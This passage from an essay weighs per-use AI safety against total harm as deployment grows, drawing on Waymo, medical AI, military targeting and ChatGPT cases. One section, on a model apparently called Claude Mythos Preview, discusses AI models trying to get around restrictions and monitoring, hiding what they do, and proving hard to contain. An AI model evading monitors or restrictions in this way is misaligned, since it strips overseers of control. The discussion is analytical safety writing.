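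Nobody has measured that share directly, but several studies measure the extra travel. *Only 54% of miles traveled by Waymos in California have a passenger* found that the cars drove 46 percent of their miles empty. Empty miles in human ride-hailing are also estimated at more than 40 percent. If the California figure held everywhere, Waymo would have about 1.2 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger aboard. That is still about two thirds below the human rate of 3.77 for all miles.

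David Zipper, who writes about transportation, told Streetsblog San Francisco (2026) that these empty miles seem to counteract the companies' safety claims. They probably cancel some of the reduction in injuries, but not most of it. His point is stronger for traffic, because an empty car takes up as much road as a full one, however safely it drives. Waymo answered similar criticism in Streetsblog USA (2026) by saying that it had only about 3,500 vehicles nationwide, while New York City alone has more than 100,000 for-hire drivers. It also said its cars would travel empty less if they could park at the curb between rides.

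Self-driving cars that people own could add much more travel than taxis do. In an experiment near Sacramento, researchers gave 43 households a private chauffeur for one or two weeks to simulate owning such a car. The households' vehicle mileage rose by 60 percent, and more than half of the increase came from trips the chauffeur made without them, such as errands. If a self-driving car had 82 percent fewer injury crashes per mile, injury crashes would still fall by 71 percent with 60 percent more driving, a rebound of about 13 percent.

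A week or two with a free chauffeur may exaggerate the effect, since people use a novelty while they have it. It may also miss slower responses, such as people moving farther from work because the commute is easier. Another study, reported by Futurism, estimated that automated vehicles raise total driving in US cities by only 6 percent. None of these estimated increases is nearly large enough to cancel a safety gain as large as Waymo's on city streets.

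### Freeways and new cities

Waymo's crash comparison leaves out freeways, where a rare mistake happens at much higher speed. The company tested on freeways for years before taking public riders on them. In November 2025, it began offering freeway rides to some riders in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, and began serving San José's airport. Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) supported the decision by citing millions of freeway miles driven with employees and guests, other testing, and consultation with safety officials, but it gave no freeway crash rate.

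By May 2026, some of Waymo's cars were driving past ramp-closure signs into construction zones, according to CBS News (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Waymo paused freeway rides, and in June it filed a recall, a formal notice of a safety defect, that described more than a dozen such incidents. Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* that Waymo updated the software and began returning to freeways around the end of July.

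The update did not solve the problem. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 south of San Francisco. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the next day another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety." Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets.

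*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo filed two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the fix. The other followed a collision and concerned police directing traffic by hand. Waymo reported no injuries or collisions from the freeway closures, so California acted on near misses in that case.

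A good record in one setting may not carry over to another. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing told regulators that a subsystem's success in a military tanker was enough evidence to use it in the 737 MAX. The new version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. Waymo had better evidence for freeway driving, because it tested its cars on freeways. But the 95 percent reduction in serious crashes that it cites to defend its safety comes from surface streets, so it can't show whether the cars recognize a closed freeway lane.

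Injury rates can also miss dangerous behavior on ordinary streets, such as passing a stopped school bus without hitting a child. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that federal investigators are looking into nearly 3,000 Waymo cars after some of them passed stopped school buses. Most of the violations happened after the company said it had installed a fix. In a separate incident in January, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and two federal agencies are investigating.

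Waymo was expanding quickly when California intervened. In October 2026, the company opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, began rides to the Las Vegas airport, and announced nearly 250 square miles of new territory across five of its service areas. It now operates in 15 metropolitan areas, but its crash comparison covers five. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week on surface streets, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

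MIT researcher Bryan Reimer told Sataua that a company that wants to expand has to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers. At its present rate, Waymo would have had about 60 injury crashes in the 92 million miles it drove in its main markets in early 2026. A fleet that drove ten times as far would have about 600, compared with almost 3,500 for human drivers over the same distance. People might still demand the margin Reimer describes because they see the 600 crashes and not the ones that were avoided.

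Strictly requiring further improvement also has a downside. If Waymo delayed a city launch until its cars were twice as safe, people there would keep riding with human drivers until then. Waymo cites modeling by the research organization RAND in which deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. That argument works for trips that replace human driving, but it is weaker on freeways until someone has measured how often driverless cars crash there.

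### Eye exams and prescriptions

Medical licensing has kept most final decisions with clinicians, partly because an error can be serious and someone has to be responsible for it. An early exception in the United States was IDx-DR, which the Food and Drug Administration authorized in April 2018. The system analyzes photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes that can lead to blindness, and gives a result without a specialist interpreting the images.

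Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested the system on people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. It detected 87 percent of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91 percent of those without it. The researchers had set minimums of 85 and 82.5 percent in advance. Unlike Waymo's freeway record, this evidence came from a trial of the exact task the regulator was asked to allow.

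Wider use of AI eye exams can reduce harm even though the exams still miss some patients. In a trial of 164 young people with diabetes, Wolf and colleagues (2024) offered one group an AI eye exam during a clinic visit and referred the other to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed an exam, compared with 22 percent of the other group.

Suppose 100 patients have the disease and these rates apply to them. An AI system that examines everyone and detects 87 percent of cases misses 13 people, some of whom may then skip a later exam because they think their eyes are healthy. A specialist who detects every case but sees only 22 of the patients misses 78.

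In January 2026, Utah allowed AI to go beyond diagnosing a single disease and renew prescriptions. The state and the company Doctronic announced a pilot in which Doctronic's system questions a patient and can then renew any of about 190 common drugs without a doctor deciding the case. Utah waived its usual rules under a program for trying out AI, but excluded pain medicines, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections.

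Doctronic's evidence was less relevant to renewing prescriptions. Politico (2026) reported that the company had compared its system with clinicians in 500 urgent-care cases and found that their treatment plans agreed 99.2 percent of the time. In some of the four or so disagreements, the clinician may have been wrong. But urgent care mostly involves new complaints, while the danger in a routine renewal is that something has changed since the last one. The patient's kidneys may be failing, or another doctor may have prescribed a drug that interacts with the one being renewed.

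Utah also requires doctors to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system handles that class alone, so exposure grows one class at a time. If doctors found no errors in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2 percent, at 95 percent confidence, or 1,200 errors in 100,000 renewals. The real number would probably be much lower, and many errors would do no harm, but 250 cases are too few to rule out rare, deadly errors.

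The pilot's effect on total harm also depends on what happens to patients without it. Utah presented faster renewals partly as a way to lower costs and keep people from running out of medicine. A patient who goes two weeks without a blood thinner because the doctor's office is slow to respond is also in danger. To find out whether the pilot helps, the state would have to count these lapses as well as bad renewals.

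Early success could also make people less watchful. Kroll and colleagues describe the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed and injured hospital patients in the 1980s. People were so confident in its design that they ignored or discounted reports of accidents. A prescribing system that passed its first 250 reviews would give doctors a similar reason to assume that a patient's later problem had some other cause.

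The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, takes a more general approach. It would let an AI system prescribe drugs if the state allowed it and the Food and Drug Administration had authorized the system. This would work much like a release gate, and its effect on patients would depend on the evidence the agency required for each kind of prescription.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

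Pentagon policy requires people to exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force, and a company that supplies an AI model can set its own limits. Anthropic barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use the model for any lawful purpose.

Amodei refused to drop the limits. In a February 2026 statement, he wrote that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons." But he thought such weapons might one day prove critical to national defense, and he said Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make the systems more reliable.

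Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons would weaken as the model made fewer mistakes, unlike its objection to mass surveillance, which would stand however well the model worked. If researchers greatly reduced how often a model confuses a civilian with a fighter, they would make each attack safer but also remove the company's stated reason for keeping the model out of weapons. Whether civilians ended up safer would then depend on how many attacks used these weapons and who would otherwise have carried out those attacks.

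After the government broke with Anthropic, OpenAI cited safeguards to defend its own deal for classified work. It said that its models would run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, that it would keep control of its safety filters, and that employees with security clearances would stay involved. OpenAI argued that its agreement therefore offered more protection than earlier classified deals, including Anthropic's.

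The safeguards address some real dangers. A drone that loses its connection can't rely on a model in the cloud, so the cloud-only rule makes it harder to build the model into a weapon. But an analyst can still ask a cloud model to help choose targets for a crewed aircraft. OpenAI's announcement described how the company would control the system but gave no error rate for military tasks, which makes it hard to estimate the harm from one use or from many.

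### Maven in Iran

Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, played a more direct part in combat. It grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017 and used software to find objects in drone footage. Maven now combines intelligence and helps people select and process targets, but a person still approves each strike.

The military used Maven even though it was less accurate than soldiers. Bloomberg (2024) reported that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven, and that Maven did much worse in snow. But an officer using Maven could approve as many as 80 targets an hour instead of 30. Palantir may have improved the system since then, but these figures suggest that Maven's early appeal was speed.

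After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That averages one target every 86 seconds, though each decision may have taken longer, since many people can work at once and planners can prepare targets long before a war. At that scale, even a small error rate could produce many mistaken strikes in a day. If one target in 200 were wrong, 100 strikes a day would include one mistake every two days on average, while 1,000 would include five a day.

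One American strike on a school in Minab, southern Iran, killed about 120 children. Newsweek reports that press accounts citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India (2026).

Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web reported that Amodei had said a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike.

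The reported causes could all be true. Old intelligence can mislead people without AI, so the same strike might have happened with slower methods. The argument against Maven is that a faster process gives people less time to question an old record and lets them act on more such records in a day. Without the Pentagon's findings, outsiders can't tell whether that happened at Minab. The strike is therefore strong evidence of how much harm a targeting error can do, but it provides little evidence about how much of that harm AI caused.

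Amodei's answer also suggests that harm from AI in classified systems can be harder to track than harm from driverless cars. Waymo has to report its injury crashes to the federal government, so the company and its critics can argue from the same data. A company whose model runs inside a classified system may never learn that the model contributed to a death. It then can't correct the fault or count the death when estimating total harm.

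### How clearly safety evidence opened each setting

One way to judge how much safety evidence mattered is to ask whether worse evidence would have prevented the AI's deployment. By that test, it mattered most for eye exams. The regulator had a trial of the specific task, with minimum results set in advance, and would probably have blocked the system if it had failed.

Waymo's service on city streets ranks second. Its crash record is far larger, and an independent study supports the main finding, but most of that record came after Waymo's first permissions, and the company had strong commercial reasons to expand. Freeways rank third. There was little public evidence when Waymo opened them to its riders, but California closed them to the service again when the cars kept making mistakes.

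Utah's prescription renewal pilot comes fourth. Lower costs and easier access were central to the case for it, and Doctronic's main comparison tested a task other than renewing prescriptions. But doctors review the first 250 renewals, so they still have a chance to catch problems before the system works alone.

OpenAI's classified agreement ranks fifth because the opportunity came from a political fight over another company's limits, though the safeguards made the deal easier to defend. Maven ranks last because the military was already using it when soldiers were better than it was at recognizing tanks.

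## Total harm and rare disasters as AI use grows

In October 2025, 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations each week that showed signs of suicidal planning. If that share fell by a third, to 0.10 percent, while ChatGPT grew to 1.2 billion users, the number of people would still be 1.2 million.

These people showed distress while using ChatGPT, which doesn't mean that ChatGPT harmed them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) notes that emotional distress exists in every society. As the number of users grows, so will the number in distress, even if the chatbot has no effect on them. The conversation may help some of them, since people with suicidal thoughts often struggle to get timely support (*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, 2026).

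OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026 (*An update on our mental health-related work*, 2026) and that it has since passed 1 billion (*A milestone in expanding access to AI*). At 1 billion users, the number would be 1.5 million if the share stayed at 0.15 percent, and the share would have to fall to 0.12 percent to keep the number at 1.2 million. CTV News quotes OpenAI's explanation of its growth: "As people gain confidence in the technology, they use it more deeply." But people can also gain confidence because the answers are more useful, so the remark doesn't show that safety improvements attracted them.

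The harm depends on how ChatGPT responds to these users. OpenAI reported a 65 percent cut in the rate of undesirable answers in conversations about suicide and self-harm. If those conversations grew in line with total users, from 800 million to 1 billion, there would still be 56 percent fewer undesirable answers than before. The added users would offset only about 13 percent of the expected reduction.

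OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change these figures a lot because the conversations are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 800,000 of 800 million users really show signs of suicidal planning, and OpenAI's detector finds 720,000 of them. If it also wrongly flags 6 in every 10,000 other users, it adds about 480,000 people, for a total of 1.2 million, or 0.15 percent of users. Halving the false alarms would lower the reported share to 0.12 percent without any change in the users. The answers are also difficult to judge, and the clinicians who rated them for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

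Researchers still rely on the October 2025 estimate. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, from November 2026, cites it, and OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports better test results but doesn't update the estimated share of users. In long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe responses rose by 50 percent. How much unsafe responses fell depends on the starting rate, which OpenAI doesn't give. They would have fallen by three quarters if safe responses rose from 60 to 90 percent, but by only a third if safe responses rose from 40 to 60 percent.

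Other published figures are hard to combine with OpenAI's. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* that estimates of how often people bring emotional needs to chatbots "diverge sharply." One AI developer found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01 percent of messages, while the advocacy group Common Sense Media found that 72 percent of teenagers had used chatbots as companions. Both figures could be right, because using a chatbot as a companion doesn't imply an emergency, and the first figure is a share of messages rather than people.

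### What incident reports can show

Incident databases collect cases in which an AI system may have contributed to harm. One entry in the AI Incident Database concerns the lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine. According to the complaint, he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, came to confide in it over thousands of chats, and died by suicide in April 2025. Developers can learn what to test from a detailed case like this. Here, the danger grew over months, so a test of single messages could have missed it.

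Such cases cannot show how often the same thing happens. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) notes that the public record contains only a limited number of crisis cases and that their overall frequency and causes remain unclear. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* reviews press reports of delusions, self-harm and suicide after intensive chatbot use. Journalists have good reason to report the worst cases, but few will hear about a user who became slightly more isolated or one who felt better.

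Changes in the number of reports are also hard to interpret. If reported incidents triple in a year while use grows by half, the rate per use seems to have doubled. But if journalists and lawyers used to find 10 percent of cases and now find 20 percent, the true rate hasn't changed, and the true total has grown by half. Estimating total harm from a database requires knowing how many people used the system, what share of cases were reported, and what would have happened to its users without it.

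### Better aligned but riskier

ChatGPT's growth mostly multiplies harm that users already face, but a more capable system can also cause harm that earlier systems could not. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos Preview, which it was withholding from general release, appeared to be its best-aligned model so far, meaning the one that most reliably acted as its developers intended. Anthropic still thought the model probably posed more risk from misaligned behavior than any of its earlier models, though the risk was very low.

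Anthropic explains this with a comparison to mountain guides in its system card, the safety document it published with the model. A skilled and careful guide may put clients in more danger than a careless beginner does, because people hire the skilled guide for harder climbs.

Anthropic estimates the risk from how likely the model is to attempt something harmful and how likely the attempt is to succeed despite monitoring and security. As an invented example, suppose an older model tries to get around its restrictions in 1 of every 10,000 tasks and succeeds in 1 percent of those attempts, for one success per million tasks. A newer model is better aligned and tries half as often, but it is also more capable and succeeds in 5 percent of its attempts, for 2.5 successes per million tasks. If staff also give the newer model ten times as many tasks, the expected number of successes is 25 times the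 older model's.

Mythos Preview's skill at software and hacking made it better at working around restrictions, and its greater autonomy added to the risk. Anthropic considers this kind of harm very unlikely when a model can't reliably do complex technical work and people review everything it does. It expects more danger when a model works with as little oversight as a senior engineer gets.

Trust in earlier models can also carry over to new ones, though this effect is less visible. Anthropic reasons that heavy use of its earlier models would probably have exposed signs of any dangerous goals they were pursuing, and that a new model built in much the same way is probably safe too. But it gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview, because the gain in capability over Opus 4.6 was larger than between previous releases. The earlier models' good record is also weaker evidence that a new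 model is safe if the new model is better at hiding what it does.

Anthropic also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security work on the model. It didn't think the errors posed significant risks at this level of capability, but wrote that the same standard of rigor would be insufficient for more capable models. The same quality of safety work therefore leaves more risk as models become more capable.

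None of this proves risk compensation, since people might have given a more capable model harder work even if its alignment had not improved. Later evidence, such as Mythos 5's hacking skill and the November accounts of internal models that were hard to contain, fits the rise in danger. But the comparison with the mountain guide also requires the newer models to be better aligned, and this evidence doesn't show whether they were.

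### The doomed climber

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne also use a climber, but to make a more radical argument. They imagine a woman who has started up a rock face and is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk, which will improve her grip but only delay her fall. If she falls now, she will break a few bones. With the chalk, she will fall from higher up and may die, so a bystander should refuse to give it to her.

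The argument about AI has four premises:

1. AI will certainly have a serious safety failure at some point.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. We shouldn't do something that we expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present a puzzle in which apparently sound reasoning leads to the highly implausible conclusion that we shouldn't provide certain safety measures. They challenge readers to say which premise is false. They exempt most ordinary safety measures, such as sterilizing a scalpel, which doesn't make it more dangerous over time.

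They suggest defining an AI failure as an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths, though they think other definitions would also work. Under this definition, the early failure they would prefer would be among the deadliest accidents in history, which makes it much harder to accept than a broken ankle.

The first premise is the easiest to attack, because safety work can prevent a disaster as well as delay one. Suppose that without a safety measure AI will certainly cause a disaster that kills 10,000 people, and that with it any disaster will come later and kill 50,000. If the later disaster is also certain, the measure leads to 40,000 more deaths. But if the measure cuts the chance of any disaster to 10 percent, expected deaths fall to 5,000. The measure reduces expected deaths as long as it cuts the chance below 20 percent.

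Cappelen and colleagues describe an *optimist* who believes that safety can improve fast enough to keep disaster from being certain. A constant 10 percent chance of disaster each year would make a disaster all but certain in the long run. If the chance instead started at 10 percent and halved every year, there would be an 81 percent chance that no disaster ever happened.

The three philosophers doubt that safety can keep improving like this. It depends on people to write the rules and operate the off switches, and people make mistakes. Near-perfect safety also requires precise control, whereas almost any careless use of great power does damage. Developers could use AI to improve safety, but if the power to do harm got ahead of safety even briefly, the result could be disastrous.

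These are good reasons to expect that some risk will always remain, but they don't make failure certain within any period that matters. If the chance of disaster stayed at 1 in 1,000 a year, a disaster would take nearly 700 years to become more likely than not. The argument would depend on how much worse the disaster became during that time. If there is a limit to the damage, delay eventually stops making the outcome worse. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge this about the climber, whose worst outcome is death, but they are less sure that the damage from AI has a limit.

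The *mitigator* accepts that AI will fail and tries to limit the damage, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues reply that some damage, such as death, is irreversible, and that mitigation can backfire by making the timing of failures less predictable. For example, if damage equals the square of the number of years before failure, a failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage. An equal chance of failure in year 5 or year 15 has the same average date, but the expected damage is (25 + 225)/2, or 125 units. If damage grew at a steady rate instead of accelerating, spreading out the dates would make no difference.

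They concede that a climber might go higher and still be safer if someone fixed handles to the rock, because she would be less likely to fall and could also grab a handle on the way down. A limit on the accounts and computers that an AI agent can reach may work the same way, because it prevents some failures and makes others less severe. The argument is therefore weaker against safeguards that limit damage than against those that only postpone it.

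### Small disasters and later ones

The *holist* objects to judging safety by the first disaster alone. In one of the philosophers' examples, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. If you save it, the first attack is on the town and kills 15 times as many people, but total deaths fall from 432,000 to 430,000, so you should obviously save it.

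Cappelen and colleagues answer that the village's destruction might lead the town to protect itself. In their example, this would justify letting the village burn only if it lowered the chance of the attack on the town by more than 2,000/30,000, or about 7 percentage points. Even then, many people would refuse to sacrifice the village. For AI, the argument depends on how reliably a smaller disaster would lead people to prevent a larger one.

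An early AI failure might teach engineers a great deal without changing what their employers do. Kroll and colleagues argue that people knew beforehand of the hazards behind Chernobyl, Bhopal and the explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger*, disasters commonly seen as freak accidents. In their account, social, political and economic pressures kept organizations from acting on them. Some people at NASA and its contractors, for example, knew that a rubber seal on the shuttle could fail in the cold.

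Another version of holism favors letting AI develop because its benefits may outweigh even a terrible failure. Cappelen and colleagues think this is a gamble, since an AI that could cure cancer could also create a virus. But they accept the same reasoning for aviation, where they think mass travel is worth it even though safety checks may have led to bigger planes and deadlier crashes.

One of their replies to the holist doesn't assume that failure is certain. They write that if AI seems safe, it will attract more money, which will speed up the development of dangerous systems. This is risk compensation by investors, and it may well happen, but the paper doesn't measure how much money a given safety improvement attracts. Wei Dai's later argument about hidden problems also avoids the first premise, because it needs only some chance that solving the visible problems leads to deployment while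 hidden ones remain.

### Building behind the levee

Levees are an example of protection that prevents small losses but leaves the risk of a large one. A levee keeps out ordinary floods, so the land behind it looks safe and people build there. When a flood breaks or overtops the levee, there is more to destroy. Geographers call this the levee effect.

*The Hidden Value of Soft Infrastructure for Urban Flood Adaptation* (2026) estimates that levees reduce losses by up to $20,000 per flood insurance policyholder in metropolitan areas, more than any other measure it compares there.

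That figure doesn't measure the levee effect, because the saving per policyholder can stay the same even if the number of policyholders triples. The study of the Sny levees on the Mississippi doesn't measure it either, because it covers how the levees change the risk to a given set of homes, not how many people built there because of them. A hypothetical town can show what the extra construction would do. Without a levee, a small flood costs each house $20,000 once every 10 years on average, and a great flood costs each house $200,000 once every 200 years. The levee stops all small floods but no great floods.

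| | Houses | Average yearly loss per house | Average yearly loss for the town | Loss in a great flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No levee | 1,000 | $3,000 | $3 million | $200 million |
| Levee, no new houses | 1,000 | $1,000 | $1 million | $200 million |
| Levee, houses double | 2,000 | $1,000 | $2 million | $400 million |
| Levee, houses triple | 3,000 | $1,000 | $3 million | $600 million |

If the number of houses doubles, the levee still saves the town $1 million a year on average, but the great flood does twice as much damage. That may be a reasonable trade if the town can pay for the flood when it comes. If the number of houses triples, the levee no longer saves money on average. Fewer new houses are enough to cancel the saving if water rushing through a broken levee does more damage than a slow flood would have. Some of the new residents would otherwise have built on another floodplain,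 though, so their houses add less to the region's losses than to the town's.

Some flood protection doesn't hide the danger in this way. *The Hidden Value of Soft Infrastructure for Urban Flood Adaptation* finds that flood warnings and emergency response save nearly $10,000 per policyholder. A warning doesn't keep the land dry, so it probably gives people less reason to build there.

### When a good record hides a large loss

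An AI safeguard can work like a levee if it prevents frequent small errors and people respond to its success by giving the system control over something much more valuable. For example, a company might use an AI agent to handle routine payments. Ordinary errors cost $1 million a year, and the yearly chance of one very large loss is 1 in 10,000. A better version of the agent cuts the cost of ordinary errors by 90 percent. The company then lets it manage the main accounts, which raises the yearly chance of the very large loss to 1 in 1,000.

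| Size of the very large loss | Average yearly loss before | Average yearly loss after |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1.01 million | $0.2 million |
| $1 billion | $1.1 million | $1.1 million |
| $10 billion | $2 million | $10.1 million |

If the very large loss is $100 million, the average loss falls by 80 percent even though the disaster is ten times as likely. The company might sensibly accept this. At $1 billion the average loss no longer falls, and at $10 billion it rises to about five times what it was.

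The company's own experience would do little to help it tell these cases apart. It would have a 99 percent chance of going ten years without the very large loss, and in that time its managers would see only the 90 percent drop in ordinary errors. They would need about 3,000 years without such a loss to be 95 percent confident that the yearly chance was below 1 in 1,000. Pooling one year's records from 3,000 companies would give the same confidence only if their failures were independent. If all of them used the same model, one flaw could cause losses at all of them at once.

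Engineers can try to calculate the chance instead, by estimating how often each part fails and multiplying the estimates. Kroll and colleagues warn that organizations often assume each failure is unlikely and then ignore combinations of failures. They add that accidents can happen even when every part works as intended, so a model that passes its safety tests may still be part of an unsafe system.

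Suppose the payment agent has a filter and a separate monitor, and each misses 1 dangerous transfer in 1,000. If the engineers assume these mistakes are unrelated, they will calculate that both miss the same transfer 1 time in 1,000,000. But if one kind of disguise fools both, and 1 dangerous transfer in 10,000 uses it, about 1 in 10,000 gets through, a hundred times as many as they calculated.

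## Rules that limit total harm

Casualty cut-offs and AI release gates apply to one strike or one model at a time, so total harm can grow even when every decision follows the rules. To prevent that, a government can cap total harm, cap exposure, tighten the per-use standard as use grows, or make the decision-maker pay for the harm.

### Four kinds of rule

Congress created the US acid rain program in 1990, which limited total harm by capping the sulfur dioxide that power plants could emit each year. A company that wanted to burn more coal had to burn it more cleanly or buy permits from another company. Regulators could enforce the cap because they could measure emissions at the smokestack. Civilian deaths are much harder to count, and an army that has to stop bombing at 100 deaths has a reason not to look for all of them.

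A limit on exposure is easier to check, because it restricts how often or where people use a technology. In the earlier model of a single AI developer, doubling safety work from 20 to 40 lowered survival from 0.61 to 0.47, because the developer tripled its use of AI. If a regulator had held use at its old level, survival would have risen to 0.78. The safety work would still have raised the developer's expected value from 12.1 to 15.6, though it could have reached 18.9 by expanding. But a fixed limit also blocks new uses that would do far more good than harm.

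A per-use standard can allow growth if it tightens at the same pace:

allowed harm per use = allowed total harm ÷ number of uses

The AI model in the earlier example gave 1 dangerous answer in 10 million requests. If its use grows tenfold, the standard has to become 1 in 100 million to keep total harm the same, so the developer must remove 90 percent of the remaining failures. To be 95 percent confident that the model meets the first standard, a tester needs about 30 million requests without a dangerous answer, and for the second about 300 million. If each dangerous answer among the new requests also did twice as much damage, the standard would have to be 19 times as strict instead of 10.

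If liability makes a company pay for every injury its AI system causes, the company has a reason to stop expanding deployment when the added harm outweighs the added value. Nobody has to guess the right number of uses in advance. Liability works poorly when victims can't trace the cause of their injuries or when the harm exceeds what the company owns. For example, a company worth $100 billion can pay for at most a tenth of a trillion-dollar disaster.

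### Targets for aircraft and reactors

Aviation regulators mostly set targets per flight hour. In the United States and Europe, each type of failure that would destroy an airliner should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived this limit from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million hours, attributing a tenth of those accidents to aircraft systems and assuming that each aircraft had 100 possible failures of this kind. If all 100 occurred at the maximum allowed rate, airlines flying 50 million hours a year would have five such accidents annually. At 500 million hours, they would have 50, even though every aircraft still met the standard.

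Other aviation targets do take traffic into account. In 1997 a White House commission recommended cutting the US fatal accident rate by 80 percent within ten years. It cited a Boeing projection that, at the existing accident rate, growing traffic would lead to an airliner crash somewhere in the world almost every week by 2015. Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic control, went further and aimed to keep the *number* of accidents caused by air traffic control from rising. It used traffic forecasts to turn that aim into a limit of 1.55 accidents per 100 million flight hours. This per-use standard comes from a limit on total harm, but it doesn't adjust if traffic grows faster than forecast.

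Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to nearby residents' risk of accidental death, and plant operation should add no more than 0.1 percent to their risk of fatal cancer. The commission also uses a guideline of less than one damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. That allows about one damaged core a century with 100 reactors, and about one a decade with 1,000. Neither the goals nor the guideline becomes stricter as a country builds more plants. However, advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency proposed that future plants be ten times safer than existing ones, which would limit 1,000 new reactors to about one damaged core a century.

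### The Afghanistan directives

General Stanley McChrystal took command of ISAF, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, in June 2009, and on July 2 he issued a tactical directive that restricted the use of force near civilians. *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians* (Garamone, 2009) explains that troops could call for bombs on a residential compound only under very limited conditions. If Taliban fighters took cover in a compound, troops could pull back and wait them out. Afghan forces would search homes, and ISAF troops could fire into a mosque only in self-defense. The Los Angeles Times (2009) reported that the aim was to reserve close air support for troops in imminent danger of being overrun.

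The directive limited strikes where they were most likely to kill families, but did not cap the total number of bombs. McChrystal also had a military reason for it. *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy* (Felter and Shapiro, 2017) describes an ISAF study which found that attacks on coalition troops stayed higher for 14 weeks after ISAF killed civilians. Commanders were therefore already bearing some of the harm they caused, and in the directive McChrystal asked them to take it into account.

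The United Nations mission in Afghanistan (UNAMA) counted 552 civilians killed by air attacks in 2008 and 359 in 2009, according to its *Annual Report on Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict, 2009* (2010). It counted 171 in 2010, according to its *Parties to Afghan Conflict Should Escalate Protection of Civilians in 2011* (2011). The Afghanistan Analysts Network quotes UNAMA's figures for the first halves of 2009 and 2010, and subtracting these from the annual totals gives the figures for the second halves. The weapon counts come from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Airpower Operations in Afghanistan* (2010) for 2008 and from AFCENT's *Combined Forces Air Component Commander 2008-2013 Airpower Statistics* for later years.

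| Period | Weapons released | Civilian deaths from air attacks | Deaths per 1,000 weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 5,051 | 552 | 109 |
| January–June 2009 | 2,081 | 191 | 92 |
| July–December 2009 | 2,066 | 168 | 81 |
| January–June 2010 | 1,439 | 69 | 48 |
| July–December 2010 | 3,661 | 102 | 28 |

Aircraft released almost exactly as many weapons in 2010 as in 2008, but civilian deaths from air attacks fell by 69 percent. In the second half of 2010, aircraft released 76 percent more weapons than in the last six months before the directive limiting where they could bomb, and killed 47 percent fewer civilians. But civilian deaths rose by about half between the first and second halves of 2010, when bombing more than doubled. A rule about where to bomb can't stop total deaths from rising if bombing increases enough.

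The timing fits the directive less well. Deaths per weapon had already fallen before July 2009, and they fell only a little in the six months after it, in large part because of one strike. On September 4, aircraft bombed two hijacked fuel tankers in Kunduz while villagers were collecting the fuel, killing 74 civilians. Without that strike, the rate for the half-year would have been about 45. Felter and Shapiro use a broader measure, the number of civilians ISAF killed or wounded per combat incident. That measure fell by half, from about 0.04 to 0.02, but the fall began in late May, before the written directive.

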